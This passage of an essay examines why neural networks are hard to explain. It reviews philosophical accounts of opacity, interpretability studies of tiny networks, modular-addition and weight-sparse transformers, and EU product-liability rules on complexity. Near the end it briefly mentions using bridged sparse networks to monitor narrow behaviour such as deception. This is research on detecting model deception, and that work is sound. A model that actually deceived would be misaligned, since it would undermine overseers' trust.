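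A full list of weights may also include irrelevant details. Philosophers of explanation discuss a case in which someone casts a spell on some salt, puts it in water, and explains that it dissolved because all hexed salt dissolves. The premises are true and the logic is valid, but the spell made no difference. Erasmus and colleagues agree that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, but they deny that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant. The pruning results that Søgaard cites give some reason to doubt this. They suggest that many of a network's parameters make little difference to most outputs, and the full list doesn't show which ones matter.

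The thesis survives most of these objections, but mainly because its standard for an explanation is so low. The code and input of a deterministic program entail its output, so by this standard every such program is explainable. A patient who asked why the network rated her tissue as dense would receive 11 million numbers. Erasmus and colleagues would agree that she needs something better. They have a good answer to anyone who thinks complex networks have no explanation, but people who call a network opaque usually mean that nobody can give them an explanation they can use.

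### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks when scientists can use a network to understand something else, such as a disease. She argues that the main limit is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the network to what it is meant to represent, and that the network's complexity and opacity matter much less.

Her first case is a very simple model from 1971, in which the economist Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five are of the other kind and moves if six are. The board ends up segregated even though the rule lets coins stay where they are in the minority.

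Anyone can understand this model. But when Schelling published it, it showed only that mild preferences *could* produce segregation. Understanding how the model worked wasn't enough to know whether they did so in real cities. Nobody knew until researchers tested the idea about twenty years later and found limited support. Sullivan adds that much of what happens inside the model doesn't matter, because someone can learn from it without knowing which programming language it uses or where each coin went.

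She does accept that scientists could not use a program to explain segregation if they knew only that it turns mixed boards into segregated ones, and nothing about the preferences. But she thinks more than this is known about networks, because their developers know how training works and can use saliency maps to check roughly which features a network relies on. Such a map can show, for instance, that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

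Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to melanoma, so the link is strong, at least for white skin, which most of the training images showed.
- Deep Patient, trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical problems and is more accurate than earlier models. Yet it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests says little about who will develop it. The network may therefore rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and its link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
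- The third guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. With five pictures of each person, it was 91 per cent accurate for men and 83 per cent for women at telling which of two people was gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Here the link is very weak.

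Scientists can learn most from the first network and least from the third, and since all three are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the evidence makes the difference. The comparison shows that evidence matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because opacity doesn't vary. Testing that would require comparing an opaque network with a transparent model whose link to the world was just as strong.

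In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner are similarly optimistic about neuroscience. They accept that networks are hard to understand, but deny that neuroscientists who use them face a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding.

### Predicting without explaining

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* recounts his and Räz's objection that Sullivan does not consider explanations of why things actually happen. The objection is too strong, because she discusses such explanations for both Schelling's model and Deep Patient. But even her most favourable case, the skin-cancer network, doesn't clearly provide one. It may help a doctor explain why a mole needs a biopsy, but it doesn't explain why the mole became cancerous.

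Beisbart develops the objection in his own paper. Suppose a network correctly predicts tomorrow's temperature. To understand why the temperature will be what it is, scientists need an explanation that is at least roughly correct. They must also have good reason to accept it, and be able to use it to work out what would happen under other conditions. Beisbart reconstructs what the network offers as an argument:

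1. Today's temperatures, pressures and so on have these values.
2. Tomorrow's values depend on today's in the way that the network's function f specifies.
3. So tomorrow's temperature will be this.

The second premise may be very reliable, but it doesn't state a known law, cause or mechanism. A conventional weather simulation also takes far more steps than anyone can follow, yet scientists know it contains the equations of fluid motion, because they put them there. The simulation is opaque in Humphreys's sense and still explains the weather, so Beisbart concludes that the number of steps is not the crucial problem with networks. Scientists lack a higher-level description of what the network does with its information about the weather.

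A network can therefore have low link uncertainty and explain nothing, because strong evidence may show that it tracks correlations accurately without showing that it contains an explanation. Sullivan could reply that she means evidence about causes, since that is what she asked for with Schelling's model. Beisbart finds her definition unclear on this point. If she does mean causes, scientists first have to know which causes the network is supposed to have picked up. Researchers knew what to test in Schelling's model because its rule states the preference that moves the coins, but Deep Patient comes with no such statement.

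A network may contain an explanation that nobody has noticed, but finding it can take a lot of prior knowledge. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

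Scientists can also learn about causes without looking inside a model, by running it many times. Beisbart describes a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model made of many decision trees on records of the Earth's temperature and the factors that drive it. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences, which supports the view that people caused at least some of the warming. The inference is sound only if the model tracks the real relationship and no other cause changes along with the one removed. Scientists need to know a good deal about the climate to judge whether these conditions hold, but they don't need to know how the model works.

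Duede gives an example from mathematics. Researchers suspected that certain geometric properties of knots were connected to an algebraic one called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. They measured how strongly the network's loss responded to each input and found three that mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to define a new quantity, the "natural slope", and eventually proved a theorem that relates it to the signature. The network remained opaque, but this didn't weaken the result, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

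These cases support Sullivan more than her own comparison does. But her account leaves out that the researchers in each case knew what every input stood for, which let them turn a fact about the model into a hypothesis about the climate or about knots. Researchers don't start out knowing what the numbers in a network's hidden layers stand for.

### Numbers without meanings

Some philosophers think this lack of meaning is a large part of why networks are opaque. Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns what it has learned. He argues that what-opacity is unique to deep networks and cannot be reduced to how-opacity. A variable in a climate simulation stands for something such as humidity, even if the simulation takes too many steps to follow. A network's hidden variables have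 no such meaning, at least at first.

Boge's distinction resembles Søgaard's between training-opacity and inference-opacity, but Søgaard doubts that they are the same. Researchers also call some methods other than deep networks inference-opaque, including some that feed the outputs of several models into another model. If what-opacity occurs only in deep networks, it must be narrower than inference-opacity.

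Duede also thinks the main problem is one of meaning, and treats complexity as a separate obstacle. A large linear model is complex, but each of its terms refers to something people know. A deep network is complex and also lacks meaningful terms, so dividing it into smaller pieces would not make the pieces meaningful.

Greif traces the problem to computers in general. He contrasts them with physical models such as the machine that the economist Bill Phillips built around 1950, in which water flowing through tubes and valves represents money moving through an economy. Anyone who knows what the parts stand for can learn something about the economy by watching the machine. A computer can imitate this machine and many others using the same basic operations, so an observer can't tell from the operations alone what they represent. Monte Carlo methods, for example, which find approximate answers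 by drawing random samples, are useful both for simulating nuclear explosions and for statistical inference, though the two share no mechanism.

Greif calls this underdetermination, and argues that it does more than the complexity of algorithms to limit how well people can understand computer models. Someone has to specify which parts of a program correspond to which parts of the world. Programmers do this when they write a climate simulation, but usually nobody does it for the inside of a deep network. Models of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, use building blocks much like those of deep networks. Greif thinks these models are easier to learn from because their designers propose a match between steps in the model and processes in the brain.

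Underdetermination differs from link uncertainty. Schelling said what his coins stood for but lacked evidence. Nobody has said what a hidden unit stands for, so it is unclear what evidence would be relevant.

A unit can lack a label because nobody has found the right one. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 had no labels until researchers studied them, and the concept needed to label them was ordinary. Beisbart similarly argues against Boge that hidden variables may carry information about the world even if people find it easier to describe them as artificial neurons. He adds that after finding such a variable, scientists must still show that the network uses it to reach its prediction.

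The problem is worse if a unit responds to something people have no concept for, because no amount of searching will then find a familiar label that fits. This is the true mismatch between a network's quantities and human concepts, and nobody knows how common it is. Most hidden units have no label, but that doesn't show the mismatch is common, because most have never been studied carefully.

### Whether missing concepts matter in small numbers

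Søgaard replies that variables without a defined meaning are harmless if there are only a few. But the calculated quantity in his readable decision tree is mass, which people already have a concept of, so the example doesn't test that claim.

A fairer test would use a quantity that means nothing to people, such as an object's volume minus three times its density. Suppose a tree accepts an object if this number is above 5 and rejects it otherwise. People may not see the point of the rule, but they can easily say why it accepted one object and rejected another. Søgaard's conclusion therefore holds for this harder case too.

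It holds because the strange quantity has a short definition in familiar terms. The natural slope is another example. Mathematicians had no such concept before the network led them to it, but they can define it in one line by dividing one known quantity by another and taking the real part of the result. By contrast, the value of a unit deep inside an image network may depend on 50,000 pixels. A definition listing what the unit does with each one would be far too long to take in, so people need a concept like "curve" to stand in for the list.

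How opaque a quantity is therefore depends on how long its definition would be in terms people already know. This is a form of description length that uses human concepts in place of a programming language. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has a short description because "curve" is already a word. If a circuit of the same size detected something people could describe only pixel by pixel, knowing what it detected would hardly be easier than knowing its weights.

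Søgaard is therefore right that missing meanings are not enough to make a model opaque. But he goes too far in concluding that inference-opacity comes from size alone. His test on small models misses properties that make a model opaque only when it is large. The two circuits have the same number of parameters, yet people could explain one and not the other.

### What is left for complexity to explain

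Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network's outputs have explanations however complex the network is. They also hold that explanations become harder to understand as they become more complex, so complexity can still stop a person from grasping one. Opacity depends on what a person can say about a system, so their thesis leaves complexity with almost all of its usual role in explaining opacity. If correct, it rules out only the claim that some networks are too complex to have an explanation.

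Sullivan's argument is about understanding diseases and cities, and she accepts that a closed model can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works. Her argument is therefore not an alternative to complexity as an explanation of why networks are opaque. Complexity also affects her own question. Researchers have to find out what Deep Patient relies on before they can test whether it relies on real causes of disease, and this is harder when a prediction depends on many entries in a patient's record at once. Beisbart adds that even if scientists found an explanation inside a network, it might have too many parameters for them to reason with.

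The argument from missing meanings leaves less for complexity to explain. Two systems can have the same number of parts and steps and still differ in how well people can explain them, because only one uses quantities that people recognise. The number of parts or steps can't account for that difference, though it can account for why people need concepts at all, since a rule with three numbers in it is clear without them. Greif likewise accepts that making a network's algorithms easier to follow will often be necessary, but denies that it will be enough.

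## What very small and deliberately simplified networks show

A network with a few hundred weights should be easy to explain if size is what makes networks opaque, but it might still be hard for an expert to explain if the cause is interactions between its parts. Researchers have tested this by training tiny networks and trying to work out what they do. They have also trained larger networks with most of the connections removed, which helps show how much of a network's complexity its task requires.

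### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tries to explain what networks do from their weights, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as comparing numbers. The largest network the centre's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

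One family of these networks reads a list of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest. Each network uses the same weights at every step. With d hidden units and a list of n numbers, it has d weights for the incoming number, d² connecting the hidden units to one another, and nd for the final scores.

The smallest network in this family reads two numbers and has two hidden units and 10 weights. Its task is to find the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two. The researchers built a perfect version by hand. After the network reads the first number, a, its units hold φ(a) and φ(−a), where φ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first unit therefore stores a if it is positive, and the second stores its size if it is negative. When the second number, b, arrives, the units change to φ(b − a) and φ(a − b). The score for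 the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. Given 3 and then 5, the units hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network is a slightly inaccurate copy of this one. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, the researchers proved that the network is right by checking which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by up to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost the same. The researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

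### What counts as understanding

The Alignment Research Center holds that an explanation of this network must let us estimate its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. That is a stricter standard than knowing the network's method, which many people would count as understanding it. One way to judge the estimate is to check whether it comes closer to the true accuracy than random testing does with the same amount of computation.

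The stricter method, "surprise accounting", counts in bits every fact about the weights that the researchers had to check and that could have turned out differently, then adds any remaining surprise about the accuracy. They fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Roughly, if one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well, training supplied 40 bits of optimisation.

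For the 10-weight network, the researchers checked the signs of all the weights and whether four of them were larger than 1, which took 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in four regions took 4 more, and the two near-equalities took 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. The researchers think this total plausibly matches the work done by training.

Under this standard, a long list of cases does not count as an explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially as networks take more steps, and checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-weight network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

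| Length of list | Weights | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network | How far researchers understood the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Fully |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | 5 of its 16 hidden units |

In the 432-weight network, two of the five units the researchers explained keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and the other holds how much the latest exceeds it. After the network reads 3 and then 5, they hold 3 and 2. A third unit records how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. The other two record how far it falls short of the maximum when one particular earlier number is left out.

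These "leave-one-out" maxima are enough to solve the task. In the list 4, 9, 7, removing the 4 or the 7 leaves the maximum at 9, but removing the 9 lowers it to 7. So 9 is the largest number and 7 is the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections, and they could not match these units to any in the hand-built network.

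Readers made some progress on the problem. One found a formula that accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in four units' activity, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that disabling almost any unit badly reduced the network's accuracy, and that it made no mistakes when every input except the two largest was zero. Both called their accounts incomplete, and neither reported the kind of estimate the researchers had asked for.

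### Whether a small network can be opaque

Researchers fully understood only networks with up to 32 weights, but this does not refute Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. His test is whether experts can explain a network's outputs. They might be able to do that even when they can't calculate the network's accuracy, which is what the Alignment Research Center's test requires.

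The 432-weight network is a more serious problem for Søgaard. Even by his looser standard, the researchers could not say what most of its units contribute, and they had spent much longer on it than an inspection would normally take. The hand-built network is larger and people do understand it, which weakens the reply he could make that 432 weights is not small. Counted the same way, the hand-built network has 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 weights, although some may be zero. It does about 5,300 multiplications for a list of ten numbers, compared with about 2,900 for the trained network.

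Size therefore cannot explain why the trained network is harder to understand than the hand-built one, in which people chose a job for each unit. Most units in the trained network depend on many others, which fits the view that opacity comes from interaction. Having few units may even have made the trained network more opaque. The researchers needed 22 units to form all ten leave-one-out maxima, so a network with only 16 may have to use the same units for several jobs.

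Søgaard could still defend the weaker hypothesis that networks with a few dozen weights are transparent to experts who have enough time. The 10-weight and 32-weight networks support this, because the researchers could go through each network's cases even with little or no insight into an overall design.

Some networks are easier to analyze when they are larger. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 units and about 330,000 weights. They estimated a network's average output from its weights by tracking a few statistics, such as the mean and spread of the units' activity, from one layer to the next. Their best methods sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation required to reach the same accuracy by running the network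 on random inputs. The error in their estimates shrinks as the layers get wider.

Averages work here for the same reason as with Weaver's million billiard balls, but only while the weights are random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, particular departures from the usual statistical pattern can matter much more, and someone would have to specify which ones the method should track. Knowing the average output also falls far short of explaining any single output. But the comparison shows that 330,000 weights can be easier to reason about than 432 if the 330,000 are still random.

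### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have also explained a trained network much larger than any in AlgZoo. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1, except that their clock had 113 hours. By the dimensions they give, the network has about 227,000 weights, over 500 times as many as the AlgZoo network that researchers could not explain.

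Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. It then finds the point for a + b by using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.

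With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer one hour off would score 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose the wrong one. The network reduces this risk by adding the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer one hour off scores about −2.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it did slightly better than the intact network. The formula also accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores.

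Their explanation also accounted for grokking, the sudden improvement on new examples that Stein and Raidl list among the puzzles of training. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the circular method was developing gradually while the network still seemed only to have memorised its examples. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

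In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that small changes in a network's design could lead it to a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They called the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out the answer from its direction. This fails when the numbers are on opposite sides, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Using several circles makes up for this weakness. One Pizza network was right 33 per cent of the time with a single circle and 91 per cent with three. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the method at once, and others used stranger methods.

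Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found almost the same midpoint pattern in both, and concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. Earlier that year, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had compared the general strategy to identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one.

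Nanda and colleagues' original explanation described what goes into the network's main hidden layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that in Pizza networks the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle. This let them prove limits on the layer's error without trying every input.

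Whether researchers had explained these networks by 2023 depends on how much detail an explanation needs. The evidence for the circles has held up well, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them.

Several things made these networks easier to explain than their size suggests. A clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so researchers can test every one. Most of the network's 512 main hidden units follow a single frequency each, so they fall into a few groups that do similar work. Researchers can therefore describe the network briefly, using the theory of circular patterns that mathematicians already had.

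### What would separate size from interaction

The evidence from small networks favours the views that opacity comes from interactions between a network's parts and from the length of a description in familiar terms. Size matters mainly when a network is small enough for experts to check every case.

It is less clear how far this applies to frontier models, the most capable ones. The Alignment Research Center argues that fully understanding a language model practically requires understanding AlgZoo's networks, because language models can easily do the same tasks. That seems right, but someone could explain a single output of a language model without understanding those networks. Frontier models also store a huge number of separate facts, which networks that add or compare numbers don't need to do, so length may matter much more for frontier models.

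In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes machine learning systems as "just quantitatively more complex" than the systems that mathematicians and physicists have explained. But the director gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. The 432-weight network suggests that the number of weights is not the quantity that matters.

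An experiment could separate the effects of size and interaction by varying them independently. Researchers would train networks of several widths on the same task, some with dense connections and some with sparse ones, and choose networks with similar accuracy. Teams of experts would study each network for a fixed time, then predict how its outputs would change if someone altered particular weights. Size would be the better explanation for opacity if the predictions got worse mainly with width, and interaction would be if they got worse mainly with density.

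### How much of the complexity a task needs

AlgZoo's hand-built networks also bear on Brooks's distinction between essential complexity, which comes from the task, and accidental complexity, which doesn't. A short program can find the second-largest number by storing the two largest numbers so far and their positions. Most of what makes the 432-weight network hard to follow is therefore accidental.

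In an earlier challenge, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, trained a transformer to label inputs according to a secret function and invited people to recover the function from the network. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn made a strong case that nobody could feasibly recover the function as pseudocode. Casper accepted this as a qualified solution.

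These tasks are far simpler than predicting text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, in which researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could interact with only a few others.

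They then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well when the activity of every unit outside the circuit was replaced with its average. The circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network that was equally good at predicting code.

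The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. That value determines which mark the network writes.

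A second circuit determines whether the network closes one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list should dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets, a mistake nobody had built into the test. The network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability, which may well use a similar method.

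The figure of 16 probably overstates the difference, because Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting connections but shrank it by removing units. In a dense network, each remaining unit keeps its connections to all the remaining units it can feed into, even if many of those connections hardly matter. They acknowledge that removing connections directly would be better. They also chose three circuits to study by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

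In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have a purpose that people can state. They set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after words like 'called' or 'shouted'". They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

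Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the text covered by the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, the remaining text accounts for 10 per cent. This rule would pass, because the researchers required at least 75 per cent in the first test and at most 25 per cent in the second. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

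On text that the language model had not seen, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of the networks from Gao and colleagues had a rule that reliably passed, as did 9.6 per cent in another sparse network. The figures for two dense networks were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best network about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no rule that reliably passed. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

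### The price of a simpler network

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense networks of similar ability. Making a network sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones the same led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

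This makes Brooks's distinction harder to apply. The extra connections in a dense network aren't essential to the task, since a sparse network can do it without them. But they aren't careless additions either, because they let the network do more with the same computers. Superposition similarly saves units. Some of the complexity of neural networks therefore comes from using resources efficiently, and developers could remove it only by paying far more for the same performance.

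Training does not seem to favor complicated answers for their own sake. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost all of these look random and have no short description. Yet networks with random weights computed simple functions far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. This bias was strong enough to offset the much greater number of complicated functions.

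Mingard and colleagues weakened networks' preference for simple functions by choosing starting weights from a wider range, which made the networks behave chaotically. Those networks did worse on new examples when the correct function was simple. This suggests that ordinary networks succeed partly because they favour simple functions that fit the data.

A network that computes a simple function can still be hard to read. Modular addition takes one line to state, but researchers argued for more than two years about how networks do it. Mingard and colleagues measured how well a function's table of outputs can be compressed, which is not directly connected to how many units interact to produce those outputs. If anything, a bias towards simple functions makes it more likely that the complexity lies in the network. The experiment also used tiny functions, and no simple function will fit complicated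 data.

### Simple models that are just as accurate

A more direct way to show that a network's complexity is unnecessary is to find a simple model that does the job equally well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this is often possible. Her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* rejects the widespread belief that a model people can understand must be less accurate.

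One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A short rule predicts new arrests about as accurately on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so the example is weak evidence about neural networks. But it shows that a complicated procedure can be no more accurate than a very short one.

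In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr gave a general reason to expect simple models to match complicated ones. For any dataset, the Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model, because simple models can approximate many of the complicated ones. Rudin's group later argued that noisy data make the set larger. When chance decides many of the outcomes, no model can do very well, and many models do about equally well. This would explain why simple models often match complicated ones in criminal justice and lending.

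The argument is weaker for photographs and text, where the inputs are pixels or words instead of a few meaningful quantities, and the right answer depends less on chance. Nobody has found a short rule that recognises cats as well as a deep network does. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that explain a decision by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known examples, but a deep network still calculates how similar the parts are.

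There is therefore no general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Models of noisy tables of meaningful data can often be both accurate and simple. For predicting code, Gao and colleagues found that circuits can be simpler at the same level of performance if people use much more computation. In AlgZoo, the hand-built networks were more accurate and easier to understand, but people had to design them, and the one for ten numbers needed more units.

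### Whether frontier models could be simpler

The results suggest that much of the complexity of small networks comes from the networks rather than their tasks. But in every case, people already knew a simple solution or could recognise one when they saw it. Nobody knows how short a good description of legal advice or mathematical research could be. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

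They also say that their method will not produce interpretable frontier models, because sparse networks are very inefficient. They have had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest open models have trillions. A possible workaround is to train a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activity. In an early test, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on a different feature, had a weaker effect. They suggest using bridged sparse networks for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

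Researchers could measure how much complexity a task needs by starting with tasks whose shortest description they control. They might train dense and sparse networks to learn tables of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 random facts, and rules of known length. A circuit for a table of random facts cannot be much shorter than the table, so the table's size would be a baseline. If dense circuits were many times larger than the baseline and sparse ones stayed close to it, the excess would come from the network rather than the task. Researchers could then train sparse networks of increasing ability on ordinary text and measure the circuits for the same behaviour in each. If the circuits kept growing even in the sparsest networks, that would be evidence that the complexity comes from the task.

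## What unspecified complexity hides in law and public debate

Judges and officials usually can't run experiments, as researchers can, to find out which kind of complexity makes a system hard to explain. Yet in their work the word "complexity" can affect who pays for an injury, or whether someone learns why a company turned her down. Under European Union law, complexity can help a person seeking compensation for a faulty product, but it does not release a company from explaining an automated decision.

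### Proving that a product was defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products that injure people, damage their property or destroy their private data, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The person claiming compensation normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

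Article 10(4) eases this burden. A court "shall presume" the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the damage.

Suppose a neural network sets the doses in an insulin pump, and a patient collapses after an overdose. The manufacturer hands over the pump's records and the network's weights, but the patient's experts cannot say why the network chose that dose. She could argue that this makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and that a defect is likely because other patients received overdoses in similar conditions. If the court agreed on both points, it would have to presume that the pump was defective. The manufacturer could still win by showing, for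 instance, that someone had overridden the network and set the dose by hand.

According to recital 48, in the preamble to the directive, the patient should give arguments for why proof is difficult but need not prove the difficulty. She would not have to explain how the network works or which of its features make the proof hard. Under the recital, courts should consider four things that may be complex: the product, the technology, the data she would have to analyse, and the causal link. The recital gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology, but does not define complexity or provide a way to measure it.

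The vagueness does little harm here, because the court has to judge how hard the proof is rather than how complex the product is. It need not decide whether size, interaction or missing concepts make the network opaque. But it does have to check that the difficulty is real, because a boiler might use a ten-question decision tree, which is also machine learning and which an expert could read in minutes.

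Other rules in the directive deal with the first two of Burrell's forms of opacity, secrecy and lack of skill. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to, the court presumes a defect for that reason alone. If the evidence is too technical, the court can order the manufacturer to present it in an easily understood form. The presumption for complexity covers difficulties that remain after disclosure. Under a separate rule, the court should presume a defect if the law requires a product to log its operation and the manufacturer left the log out.

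The presumption for complexity may help claimants more in some countries than in others, because the directive does not define "likely". German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so a claimant there benefits considerably if she only has to show that a defect is likely. Irish courts normally require only that a fact be more probable than not, so the presumption helps an Irish claimant very little if "likely" means the same thing.

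Complexity might also help the manufacturer. Under Article 11, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It might argue that nobody could have found a fault among billions of weights, but this confuses discovering a defect with explaining it. A defect is a lack of safety, and tests on simulated patients could show that a pump gives dangerous doses even if no one can say why. The defence should succeed only if the best available tests would have missed the problem.

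The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces, which contains no such presumption, still governs older products. An older AI system can come under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, changes it substantially.

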